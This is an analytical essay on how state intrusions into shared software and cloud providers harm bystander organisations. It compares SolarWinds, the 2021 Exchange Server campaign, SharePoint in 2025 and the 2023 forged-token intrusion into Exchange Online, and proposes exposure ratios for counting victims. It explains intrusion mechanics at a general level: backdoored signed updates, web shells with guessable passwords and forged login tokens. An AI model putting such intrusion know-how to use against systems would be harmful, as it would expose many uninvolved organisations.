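# Collateral harm to third parties from state intrusions into shared cloud infrastructure

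## Shared providers, bystanders and the question of verification

Governments break into computer systems mainly to gather intelligence. Shared providers, companies whose software, cloud service or network many unrelated organisations depend on, are among the most rewarding targets. An intruder who gets into one can reach its customers. Most of these customers are bystanders of no interest to the intruder, and some are in countries that have no part in the dispute. They have started to matter for arms control as well as espionage, because some proposals would check compliance with future AI agreements by breaking into the clouds where companies train and run AI models.

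A 2023 intrusion shows how many people a single breach of a shared provider can expose. A hacking group used a stolen signing key, a secret number with which Microsoft certified that a login was genuine, to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, the group has ties to the Chinese government and was seeking intelligence. Combined with a flaw in Microsoft's login checks, the key gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Other users' mail was exposed to the same key but, as far as anyone knows, was not read.

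### How a cloud keeps its customers apart

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards agency uses, defines a cloud as a shared pool of computing resources that customers draw on over a network as they need them. The provider assigns machines, storage and bandwidth to customers and reassigns them as demand shifts. A customer can sometimes choose the country or the data centre but generally does not know exactly where its data sits. Two firms on different continents that have never heard of each other can share a physical machine. The definition also covers private clouds, which serve a single organisation, but an intrusion into one of those would affect few bystanders, so the concern here is with public clouds.

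Cloud providers work hard to keep their customers, called tenants, apart. Microsoft describes several layers of separation in Azure, its cloud. Each tenant has its own directory of users, and users in one directory cannot see into another unless an administrator there allows it. Customers' programs run inside virtual machines (simulated computers), and a layer of software beneath them, the hypervisor, stops them from interfering with one another. Filters drop network traffic addressed to somebody else. Each storage account has its own secret key. In its documentation for Microsoft 365, its office and email service, Microsoft adds that it designed its clouds on the assumption that all tenants are potentially hostile to one another.

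These are a vendor's assurances about its own product, and a reader may discount them somewhat. But the 2023 group forged logins that Microsoft's own systems accepted as genuine. It came in from the provider's side rather than from a neighbouring tenant, so it did not have to defeat the barriers between tenants.

The provider's side is the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, borrows the term from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, the data plane runs virtual machines and reads and writes files, while the control plane creates, changes and deletes these resources. When a customer starts a virtual machine, Amazon's control plane finds a physical host with room, attaches the network, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the security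 rules that decide who may connect. When the concern is harm to bystanders, it makes sense to use the term a little more broadly, for all of the provider's own systems for identity, scheduling, billing and administration, since they all serve every tenant at once.

The control plane creates the separation between tenants and must itself be able to bypass it. In Azure, for example, a component called the fabric controller allocates hardware to tenants. According to Microsoft, the controller's part of the network can open connections to the part where customers' machines run, but those machines cannot open connections back. This is a sensible defence against a hostile customer, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already in the controller's part of the network. Customers can pay for more isolation by renting an entire physical server, which removes other tenants from that machine, but the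 server still shares its network and underlying storage infrastructure with the rest of the data centre.

### Copying data and damaging systems

Computer espionage means copying data and leaving the system as it was. An attack damages the system by deleting or altering data or by stopping the machines. Governments rightly treat the two very differently, but the same access often allows both, and the difference lies in what the intruder chooses to do once inside.

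A flaw that the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025 illustrates this. It was in Entra ID, the identity service that decides who may log in to Microsoft's clouds. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reported that it could have given an attacker full access to virtually every tenant in the world, and that nobody appeared to have exploited it. Microsoft fixed it within days of hearing about it. According to Mollema's *One Token to rule them all*, an attacker could have made any change that a tenant's most powerful administrators could make, including taking over existing identities or creating new ones with any permission. That access could have let a spy read quietly for months or a saboteur lock an organisation out of its own accounts.

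Defenders who discover an intruder therefore cannot safely assume the milder case. In December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to disconnect or power down Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program, because an intruder had hidden malicious code in its updates. Three weeks later CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which two intelligence bodies also joined, described the campaign as an intelligence-gathering effort, likely Russian in origin, but qualified this as the belief "at this time". By mid-February Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, was telling reporters that the breadth of the campaign made it "more than an isolated case of espionage", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The two descriptions are compatible, because the intruder had taken data and had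 also gained access to a great many networks at once.

A third possibility is that somebody breaks a shared system by accident. On 12 June 2025 a policy change containing blank fields went into a database that Google Cloud uses to manage customers' quotas. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quoted Google's account of what followed. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and the software that read the blank fields crashed repeatedly in region after region. Google had rolled out the underlying code one region at a time, which should have contained any fault, but the faulty part of the code never ran until the policy change arrived. No intruder was involved, but an intruder in a control plane would know less about how its parts depend on one another than the engineers who built it, and would presumably be more likely to make mistakes like this one.

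### Three ways of counting the affected

There are at least three ways to count the parties affected by an intrusion. A count can include those the intruder could reach (the exposed), those whose data the intruder took or read (the accessed), or those who had to investigate or make repairs (the burdened).

Suppose a payroll company has 2,000 client firms, and a foreign intelligence service wants the staff list of one of them, a shipbuilder. The service gets into the payroll company's administrative system, from which it could open the records of all 2,000 clients. It copies the records of five, the shipbuilder and four of its suppliers. When the break-in becomes public, 1,200 clients hire investigators or reset their staff's passwords, and the other 800 do nothing. The exposed number 2,000, the accessed 5 and the burdened 1,200. The exposure ratio is the number of organisations exposed divided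 by the number accessed:

exposure ratio = 2,000 / 5 = 400

For every firm whose records the service copied, it had access to the records of 400. A high ratio means that the intruder had access to far more than it used, but the reason is not clear from the ratio alone. The service may have been disciplined, it may have had narrow interests, or the payroll company may have caught it in the first week. A low ratio does not necessarily mean less harm. If the service had copied every firm's records, the ratio would have dropped to 1 and the harm would have been much greater. The ratio is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of firms exposed and the number whose records were copied.

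The burdened count can change independently of the other two. A client whose records nobody opened still has to pay to find that out, and even a former client may have to check whether the payroll company kept its old files. "Accessed" also differs from "targeted". The four suppliers in the example might have been targets, or the intruding service might have copied their records incidentally, which would make them bystanders.

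Public reports often confuse these counts, as they did in the SolarWinds case. The CISA statement referred to about 18,000 "affected" customers and said in the same sentence that intruders had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number. An FBI statement published by the Department of Justice put the number affected at "more than 16,000". The higher figure came from the company's records of who had downloaded the tampered updates. SolarWinds later complained that journalists had taken it for the number of customers hacked, which the company estimated at fewer than 100. It also said that some of the 18,000 had never installed the update, or had installed it on a server without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact its operators. By that account, 18,000 is too high even as a count of exposed customers.

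SolarWinds had an obvious commercial interest in the smaller figure, but government numbers are close to it. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported Neuberger's count of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. According to HSToday, Neuberger distinguished potential access from compromise in the same briefing, saying that "the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises". Her count covers only known compromises, so the true number may be higher.

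Part of the confusion comes from the word "affected", which can cover anybody, but timing probably causes more of it. A provider can identify its exposed customers almost at once from sales or download records, so the exposed count is usually the first number newspapers report, and it tends to remain in use. Working out whose data the intruder took means months of going through logs, which may no longer exist. In the 2023 email case, the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier than the published date, which was based on logs that Microsoft kept for 30 days as standard. The Board also found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

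The number of affected parties also depends on the unit counted. The 2023 group's access can be reported as 22 organisations or as 503 personal accounts. The CISA statement mentions the order to disconnect Orion but gives no figure for how many organisations bore the burden of acting on it.

### Third states and neutral states

Some bystanders are states, known as third states. A third state is one that is neither the intruder nor the target or, where a treaty is involved, one that has not joined it. The term applies whether or not there is a war.

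"Neutral state" is a term from the law of neutrality, which applies during armed conflict between states and gives countries that stay out of the fighting both rights and duties. The warring parties must respect a neutral state's territory, and the neutral state must not help either side or let them use its territory as a base. A country whose ministries kept their mail on Exchange Online in 2023 was a third state but not a neutral one, because the United States and China were not at war, so the special protections of neutrality law did not cover it. Commentators sometimes use "neutral" loosely for any uninvolved country, which makes the legal position of bystanders in peacetime sound firmer than it is.

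An intrusion into a shared cloud can affect many third states. The provider may have its headquarters in one country and its data centre in a second, while the tenant operates from a third and, as Mell and Grance's definition allows, has only a rough idea of where its data is. Of the 503 personal accounts in the 2023 case, the Cyber Safety Review Board placed at least 391 in the United States and linked others to Western Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and the Middle East. Some of their owners may well have been deliberate targets, but accounts across Microsoft's whole customer base were exposed.

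### Checking an agreement from outside

States are more willing to accept limits on themselves if they can verify whether the other side is keeping to them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how verification worked for nuclear weapons. Under some of the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side relied on satellites "and presumably spies" to track the other's ready-to-use weapons. Later treaties added declarations of what each side had and where, along with on-site inspections. Satellites are among what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own methods for checking from outside whether another state is keeping an agreement.

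*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the category of national technical means to AI, where the violations to detect would be secret data centres and forbidden training runs. It lists five such means: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. The list does not include breaking into a cloud, and the closest the paper comes is a remark that a state might obtain data about a power grid through espionage.

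Whether a break-in could count as a sixth national technical means depends on which part of the definition one uses. Wasil and colleagues describe national technical means as methods that a state can use without the approval of others, and an intrusion certainly qualifies. They also describe them as methods that need little or no access from the suspected country, which fits poorly because an intruder needs a great deal of access and takes it without asking. The history is inconclusive, but if spies helped to check the early nuclear treaties, as Baker presumes, then unilateral verification has never consisted only of observing from a distance, and adding computer intrusion to the list is not a silly idea.

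The comparison between cloud intrusions and satellite surveillance is harder to sustain when other people's data is involved. A satellite photographs a site without entering anyone's systems. It also captures the neighbours' roofs, sometimes in third states, but it cannot alter a record or switch off a machine, so the neighbours have nothing to repair. A state that wanted to know what one tenant was training on a very large commercial cloud might well have to go through the control plane, which would give it some reach over every other tenant served by the same systems. No state has publicly tried this, so the best evidence of what would happen to the other tenants comes from intrusions that states have already carried out for ordinary espionage.

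## Compromised software on customers' own machines: SolarWinds and Exchange Server

Many organisations run a provider's software on their own machines instead of in the provider's cloud. The provider writes the software and issues patches, and the customer installs them and stores the data. No control plane connects these customers, so an intruder cannot reach them all from one place.

Two espionage campaigns reached many thousands of customers' own machines. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, put a back door (a hidden way in for later use) in an update to SolarWinds's Orion program, which customers then installed themselves. Early in 2021 hackers working for China used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange Server to break into customers' mail servers directly. These attributions come from the US government, and Russia denies its part. The two campaigns treated bystanders very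 differently, and there is a dispute about how much credit the Russians deserve for that.

### From the SolarWinds update to its victims

Orion lets a company's IT staff watch every server, firewall and printer on a network from one screen. It connects to almost everything, so an intruder inside it can move to other machines without attracting attention. About 33,000 organisations used it, according to *SolarWinds*, Liang and Kerttunen's case study for a European database of cyber incidents.

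Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, who led the forensic work for SolarWinds, explained the tampering in NPR's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*. In September 2019 the intruders added a harmless piece of code to Orion to see whether they could get it published, and they succeeded. In February 2020 they returned with a back door, which they swapped into the program just before SolarWinds finished building and signing it.

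A digital signature confirms that a file comes from the vendor and has not been changed since it was signed. SolarWinds had signed this file without knowing it contained a back door, so the signature was valid and security tools let the update through. Customers that checked signatures and updated promptly therefore installed the back door, which they would have avoided by neglecting their updates.

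Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update between March and June 2020. The intruders had no control over which customers did so, so they chose their targets afterwards. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then sent its operators a short message containing the network's address and a brief profile of the organisation. If the organisation looked interesting, the intruders installed more malware, including another back door that let them continue without drawing attention to the original. Then they stole staff credentials and searched for mail and files.

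Much of what the intruders wanted was in the cloud, and the customer's own machines were often just the way in. Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) found in *Broken trust* that in nearly every case the intruders abused Microsoft's identity products to get from a victim's network into its Office 365 accounts.

According to Alperovitch and Ward's *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* (2021), the SolarWinds intruders sent a kill switch, which permanently disabled their own access, to 99 per cent of their potential victims. One per cent of the 18,000 potential victims is 180, which is fairly close to the nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies that Neuberger counted. Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, and Ward explain the kill switch as a way to avoid detection, since an intruder who is active in fewer networks is less likely to be noticed.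 By some estimates, the intruders kept their access for close to nine months.

The customers knew none of this at the time. In July 2020 the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what it thought might be a bad SolarWinds update. It made sure no intruder was in the client's systems but didn't alert SolarWinds or the government, because it felt it had too little evidence. The campaign became public only in December, after somebody at FireEye, another security firm, noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the company's network, though the employee had registered only one.

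### How firm is the exposure ratio?

With 18,000 organisations exposed and 109 accessed, the calculation is simple:

exposure ratio = 18,000 / 109 ≈ 165

The SVR therefore had a way into about 165 organisations for every one it spied on. Both figures behind this ratio are uncertain. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) on its sanctions against Russia gave the number exposed as "more than 16,000 computer systems worldwide". Neuberger's count of victims covers the whole Russian campaign, and SolarWinds was only one of the ways in. Herr and colleagues cite a CISA estimate that as many as 30 per cent of the victims had no connection with SolarWinds software. The security firm Malwarebytes, for example, did not use Orion, and the intruders reached its email through applications with privileged access to its Microsoft cloud accounts.

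Her count also leaves out foreign public bodies. Liang and Kerttunen report that six EU institutions suffered "significant impact", and adding them moves the ratio slightly the other way.

| Assumption | Exposed | Accessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuberger's victims, all downloads | 18,000 | 109 | 165 |
| White House figure for exposed systems | 16,000 | 109 | 147 |
| Six EU institutions added | 18,000 | 115 | 157 |
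| 30 per cent of victims entered by other routes | 18,000 | 76 | 237 |

A ratio of exposed customers to victims between 150 and 240 is about as precise as the evidence allows, and even that range holds only if investigators found most of the victims. They may not have, since many of the affected public bodies in the United States and the EU lacked the network logs that would have shown what the intruders took. SolarWinds's objections to the figure of 18,000, if accepted, would lower the number of exposed customers.

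The same campaign produced a more extreme case at Mimecast, an email security company. Mimecast found that an intruder had obtained a certificate protecting the connections between its products and Microsoft's cloud. Up to 3,600 of its customers could have been affected, but the company believed that the intruders had targeted only a "low single-digit number" of them. If that number was three, up to 1,200 customers could have been affected for each one targeted.

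Victims outside the United States included a handful of British public bodies, six EU institutions, and companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Most were probably targets in their own right rather than bystanders to a dispute between the United States and Russia, because the intruders had selected them. The foreign bystanders were among the thousands of customers who downloaded the compromised update but whom the intruders did not pursue further.

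Some of the chosen victims were suppliers, which spread the exposure to their customers, who are not counted in the 18,000 and may never have bought anything from SolarWinds. The intruders stole the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences, saw information identifying some of its government customers, and viewed Microsoft's source code. They also broke into other software makers, any of which could have become the starting point for a similar operation.

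### Exchange Server and the rush before the patch

Microsoft sells Exchange in two forms. Exchange Online is the hosted service whose mail the 2023 group read with a stolen signing key. Exchange Server is a program that customers install on their own machines. The early 2021 campaign known as Hafnium hit these customer-run servers and did not go through Microsoft's cloud. KRIS TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges for hacking COVID-19* uses the industry's term for them, "on-premises" servers.

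The hackers knew of four flaws in Exchange Server that Microsoft had not yet fixed. They could use them to enter any affected server that was reachable from the internet, without breaking into Microsoft itself. *Eye on the Spy* (2021), an essay by the international lawyer Russell Buchan on Völkerrechtsblog, lists the 2013, 2016 and 2019 versions as affected, so running a recent version did not protect customers.

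The campaign seems to have begun as ordinary espionage. According to the Justice Department, the hackers searched the mailboxes of one victim, a law firm with offices worldwide, for particular US policymakers and for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS", the initials of China's Ministry of State Security. A spy agency looking for informers would search for those terms.

The Exchange operation expanded sharply in late February. According to Alperovitch and Ward, China learned that Microsoft planned to release a patch at the start of March, which would close the flaws and end China's chance of getting into new networks. The hackers responded by scanning practically the entire internet for vulnerable servers and breaking into every one they found, before deciding which were useful. The operation grew from a few interesting targets to tens of thousands of victims, most of them presumably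 of no interest to Beijing.

### Back doors that other people could use

The hackers left web shells on the servers they entered. A web shell is a small script that lets someone operate a server remotely by sending it requests over the web. Anyone who knows the password, if there is one, can use it. Alperovitch and Ward noted that web shells often lack a strong password, so a later intruder can sometimes use the same script to get in. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Responsible Cyber Offense* that the hackers in this campaign had left their back doors wide open, with easily guessed passwords written into the code.

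Microsoft's patch repaired the flaws in Exchange but did not remove the web shell, a separate file that stayed on the server until someone found and deleted it. An organisation that patched on the first day could therefore believe it was safe while a criminal gang or another country's spies still had a way in. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021), a senior official told reporters that owners of infected servers would have to clean them as well as patch them.

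The same official described a separate danger. When a company releases an important patch, criminals immediately study it to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The official thought that owners of vulnerable servers had "hours, not days" to install it. Criminals do this after every critical patch, and would have done so after this one even if the Chinese hackers had left no web shells behind. A ransomware attack on an Exchange server in March 2021 (in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment) therefore cannot be blamed on the earlier intruders without establishing how the criminals got in.

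It is hard to say how often criminals used the web shells. Alperovitch and Ward predicted a "massive surge" of ransomware in the following weeks, with small and medium-sized organisations suffering most. Five months later, Adams and colleagues wrote that the campaign had left tens of thousands of networks at the mercy of ransomware gangs, but that figure doesn't show how many the gangs entered. The indictment alleges that the web shells were specific to the Hafnium hackers "at the time", which suggests that other groups did not share them at first, although a guessable password could soon have let others in.

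Most American owners apparently did clean up their servers. The Justice Department says that hundreds of web shells remained on US computers at the end of March, shortly before the FBI began removing them under a court order. That is a small remainder if the original number was in the tens of thousands. But the organisations that still had web shells after a month were probably those with the fewest staff to remove them, and the figure does not cover other countries.

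### Five counts of the Exchange victims

Published counts for Exchange differ even more than those for SolarWinds, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Völkerrechtsblog, March 2021 | Users whose email accounts the hackers could enter, worldwide | At least 30,000, mostly in the US |
| Alperovitch and Ward, March 2021 | Networks whose security the campaign weakened, worldwide | Tens of thousands |
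| Adams and colleagues, August 2021 | Servers with a back door, worldwide | Hundreds of thousands |
| FBI, July 2025 | US entities targeted | More than 60,000 |
| FBI, July 2025 | US entities "victimized" | More than 12,700 |

One organisation can run several servers, and one server can hold the mail of thousands of users, so these figures cannot be compared directly. The FBI's figures are the most recent, and the bureau had four years to investigate, but they cover only the United States. Adams and colleagues' figure of hundreds of thousands is much higher than the rest, though their essay also refers to tens of thousands of networks. Some of the gap may come from counting servers rather than networks.

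If the FBI's "targeted" is treated as exposed and its "victimized" as accessed, the Exchange campaign had an exposure ratio of just under 5 to 1 in the United States, against about 165 to 1 for SolarWinds. The Exchange campaign had the much lower ratio and did much more damage to bystanders because the hackers entered so many of the systems they could reach. The comparison is rough because "victimized" might mean that the hackers read an organisation's mail or only that they left a web shell on its server. If they read the mail of just a few hundred organisations, and only those were counted as accessed, the ratio would be far higher and closer to that of SolarWinds, but all the victimized servers would still have had a back door.

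Victims in other countries included the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that took its email system offline in March 2021, and Norway's parliament, which said that the intruders had taken data. The parliament of a NATO member may well have been a deliberate target. It is harder to tell whether the banking regulator was one, because the hackers were breaking into every vulnerable server they could find.

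### Charges against two contractors

The US government has charged two Chinese men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, over the campaign. Prosecutors allege that Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network and that officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed the hacking. Prosecutors also say Xu told Zhang on 30 January 2021 that he had got into a Texas university's network. The nine-count indictment also covers the theft of COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020.

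Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025. Italy extradited him to the United States the following April, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. He pleaded not guilty in Houston, according to Cluley (2026), in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*. Xu says the police have the wrong man. The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* put his maximum sentence at 77 years and reported that China's foreign ministry had criticised Italy for handing him over. Zhang was still at large in October 2026, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts, according to Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*. Public reports show no conviction so far.

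The Justice Department says the two men it charged worked in a network of private firms that hack for profit and on which China's intelligence services rely. According to the department, these firms break into whatever they can, look for material the government might buy, and sell what it does not want to other buyers.

If this is right, it helps to explain why the Exchange hackers took so little care over whom they hit. An intelligence officer with a list of targets has little reason to open a dentist's mail server, but a contractor who sells data might find something to sell there. Bystanders of no interest to Beijing would then still be at risk, because the contractor could sell their data to someone else. This explanation rests on one government's account of its rival's methods, which no court has yet tested in this case.

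### SharePoint in 2025

In July 2025 Microsoft warned that hackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint Server, its document-sharing program. The flaws again affected only machines that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's hosted version. Microsoft named two groups that it linked to the Chinese state and a third, also based in China, that was using the flaws to spread ransomware. As with Exchange, a patch alone was not enough, because the hackers had stolen cryptographic keys from the servers and could use them to get back in. Customers also had to replace the keys.

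This repeated much of the Exchange pattern, including the mixture of spies and criminals, but early counts of victims were in the hundreds rather than the tens of thousands. The hackers also kept stolen keys, which work only for someone who has them, whereas the Exchange hackers left web shells that anyone could use after finding one and guessing its password.

### Does restraint make mass access acceptable?

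Alperovitch and Ward called the SolarWinds operation "highly targeted and even quite responsible" and the Exchange operation reckless. They thought the United States should be willing to accept SolarWinds under existing norms because it was limited in scope, was carefully executed, and did not destroy or manipulate data. Adams and colleagues largely agreed, describing SolarWinds as "somewhat responsible" and the Exchange hackers' targeting as indiscriminate. They argued that spying will continue whatever anyone says about it, so governments should concentrate on getting each other to do it with less damage.

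Part of the argument is about hypocrisy. Skingsley (2021), in *The SolarWinds hack*, called the operation "straightforward espionage" and noted that the United States itself reportedly hacks foreign governments on a huge scale. Alperovitch and Ward went further, saying American agencies would have been extremely proud of the operation. They compared it to the CIA's secret 1970 purchase of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. For decades afterwards, American intelligence weakened the machines and read the messages of governments that bought them.

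The comparison supports a charge of hypocrisy, but it is weaker as a defence of mass access. Crypto AG's customers were foreign militaries and diplomats, whom intelligence services exist to spy on. Most of the 18,000 organisations that downloaded the Orion update were not targets of that kind.

The US government took a harsher view of SolarWinds. In its fact sheet, the White House called the campaign "broad-scope" and objected that it gave the SVR the ability to disrupt computers as well as spy on them. It also objected to the "undue burden" on the mostly private victims who had to pay for the clean-up. CyberScoop reported that officials considered the campaign more than traditional espionage because of this cost. The stronger word "indiscriminate" appears in official statements about Exchange, such as the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*, which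 called that campaign "reckless and indiscriminate". Herr and colleagues, though concerned about SolarWinds, said specifically that it was not an indiscriminate act of harm.

Eichensehr (2021), in *SolarWinds*, identified the difficulty for the United States of condemning the SolarWinds intrusion without condemning what its own agencies do. Neuberger had tried to draw a distinction in February 2021, arguing that a compromise on this scale was a concern because it could become disruptive. Another official told reporters in April that an intruder can go from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye" and that defenders cannot move that fast.

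The specialists are clearly right about the number of organisations accessed. The SVR took data from about 109 organisations when it could have tried thousands. The FBI counts more than 12,700 victims of the Exchange campaign in the United States alone. Even allowing for the vagueness of "victimized", it would be unreasonable to treat the two operations as equally bad.

The number of customers exposed supports the White House's position. The SVR also created that exposure, a point the operation's defenders pass over rather quickly. The flaws in Exchange Server were accidents that left customers open to anyone who found them, and the Chinese hackers exploited them. Orion's customers had no such hole until the SVR put a back door in the software and SolarWinds delivered it to them. Disabling the back door later was better than leaving it in place, but for weeks or months only the SVR's own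 restraint had protected each of those networks from it. Russia's record gave customers little reason to rely on that restraint. In 2017 its military had used tainted software to spread NotPetya, malware that paralysed multinational companies and permanently locked tens of thousands of computers.

The White House is also right about the burdened organisations, and I doubt the specialists have a good answer to this. The kill switch prevented thousands of organisations from having their mail read, but they still had to investigate to find that out. The burden therefore tracked the number of organisations exposed much more closely than the number accessed.

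The three counts measure how many organisations the intruder could reach, but they miss the worst aspect of the Exchange campaign, which was that it exposed victims to other attackers as well. Anybody who came across the web shells left by China's hackers could use them to get into the servers, whereas Orion's customers were exposed to one disciplined service. This is the best reason for ranking the Exchange campaign as the more reckless, and I think that ranking is correct. That does not make SolarWinds acceptable, because even though the SVR was restrained in using its access, bystanders still carried the risk and much of the cost.

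Alperovitch and Ward also argue that if the United States punishes careful operations as severely as careless ones, its adversaries have no reason to be careful. They wanted a response to SolarWinds within the normal range for espionage and a tougher one to Exchange. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies, partly over SolarWinds. Its public response to the Exchange campaign was to join its allies in blaming China that July and, years later, to charge two contractors. An intelligence service comparing the two responses would not conclude that the United States punishes careless operations more severely.

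Washington's leniency might not have mattered much. By Alperovitch and Ward's own explanation, the SVR switched off its back doors to avoid being caught, and it would have had that reason however lenient Washington was. Once the Exchange hackers learned that a patch was coming, they had nothing left to gain by staying quiet, because their access to new servers was about to end whether or not anyone noticed them.

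## A stolen signing key: Exchange Online in 2023

The group that read mail in Exchange Online in 2023 forged logins, which Microsoft's servers accepted, giving it access to the mailboxes. Unlike the intruders in the SolarWinds and Exchange Server campaigns, it did not have to get code onto each customer's own machine.

### How a cloud login works

When an employee signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues a token, a small file that identifies the person and lists what they may open. The identity system signs the token with its secret signing key. The employee's computer sends the token to the mail service, which checks the signature and opens the mailbox.

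Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that the signature lets any server confirm that a token is valid without a shared list of genuine ones. This is convenient for a provider with servers all over the world, but it also lets anyone who has the key forge tokens that the mail service will accept.

The separation between tenants also depends on the check of a token's signature. One firm's staff cannot open another firm's mail because their tokens are for different accounts, but someone who can forge tokens can choose any account. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the holder of a signing key can access anything within that key's domain. The number of bystanders a stolen key exposes therefore depends on how much the provider lets one key open.

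### A consumer key that opened business mail

Microsoft has one identity system for consumers, who use services such as Hotmail, and another for businesses and governments, now called Entra ID. Each has its own signing keys. The group had a stolen consumer key from 2016, which should have worked only on consumer mail but also opened business and government accounts. Even with the intended limit, the group could have used it to read many private individuals' messages.

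Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that limit failed. In 2018 the company began publishing in one place the information needed to check both consumer and business tokens, for applications that serve both kinds of customer. Its documentation told developers to check that the key matched the type of account, but the code it supplied for checking tokens confirmed only that the signature was genuine. When the mail system moved to the combined arrangement in 2022, its developers assumed that this code made both checks, and Exchange Online began accepting tokens signed with consumer keys for business mail.

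The key was also too old. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021 but ran into delays. At the time, the company replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand. It stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. This avoided the risk of another such outage but accepted a security risk that customers could not see. Microsoft also had no automatic warning about ageing keys.

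Other large providers told the Board that they limit what a stolen key can do. Oracle requires each tenant to have its own key pair. Amazon gives each customer separate keys for its users and derives narrower keys from those to sign individual requests. Google records as many tokens as it can in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they suggest that a cloud does not have to depend on a key that opens nearly everyone's mail. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

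### Whose mail the group read

The group entered 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The Board counted four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones among the victims outside the United States.

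An intelligence service seems to have drawn up this list of targets with some care. Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted to read against the risk of getting caught. Besides mail, the group could have entered other applications that accepted Microsoft logins, but Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group did not.

The key and the flaw together exposed essentially every organisation using Exchange Online. The Board did not publish how many there were, so nobody can calculate an exact exposure ratio from its report. Even 100,000, which is surely too low for a service of this size, gives

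exposure ratio = 100,000 / 22 ≈ 4,500

compared with about 165 for SolarWinds. The true figure could easily be ten or more times higher. By the number of organisations accessed, this was a small operation, and by the number exposed it was far larger than either of the earlier campaigns.

### The customer that noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because the department had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when somebody opens items in a mailbox. The department's security team had spent three years working out what normal access looked like and had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, for anything unusual.

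The team noticed unusual access to the mail system on 15 June 2023, and several alerts followed the next day. The rule that triggered them had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent. But the team rated it a moderate event, investigated it and called Microsoft on a Friday.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device, as intruders usually do. It took ten days to realise that they were using tokens signed with one of its own keys. Microsoft had initially advised that the group was probably stealing tokens from devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, although the devices had played no part in the intrusion.

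CISA later recreated the email theft in a test, without the stolen key, and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Anyone who had the log could in principle have detected the theft, but few victims, if any, had bought the licence that included it. Few organisations that had the log studied it closely, because it is enormous, so a smaller customer might have paid for it and still missed the intruder.

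### What other customers could find out

The Commerce Department did not have the premium logs. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that it was a victim and at first dated the theft to 21 June. Microsoft later supplied logs showing that the group had first entered on 6 June. It turned on detailed logging for the department, but this recorded only new activity, and Microsoft could provide only part of the data it had for the earlier weeks. The Board found that the gaps prevented the department from fully assessing what had happened. The British victims had no detailed logs either, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

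These organisations at least knew that they were victims. An organisation that Microsoft did not contact could infer that nobody had read its mail, but it could not check, and the inference depended on the quality of Microsoft's records. Microsoft's first list of victims was also incomplete, since it initially reported three affected accounts to the British authorities and then found more.

Microsoft sent warnings by email, text message and pop-up, but some recipients took them for spam and ignored them, which made it harder to interpret an apparent lack of warning. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he changed it another way. The FBI later told him that hackers had read his account. After hearing several similar stories, the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

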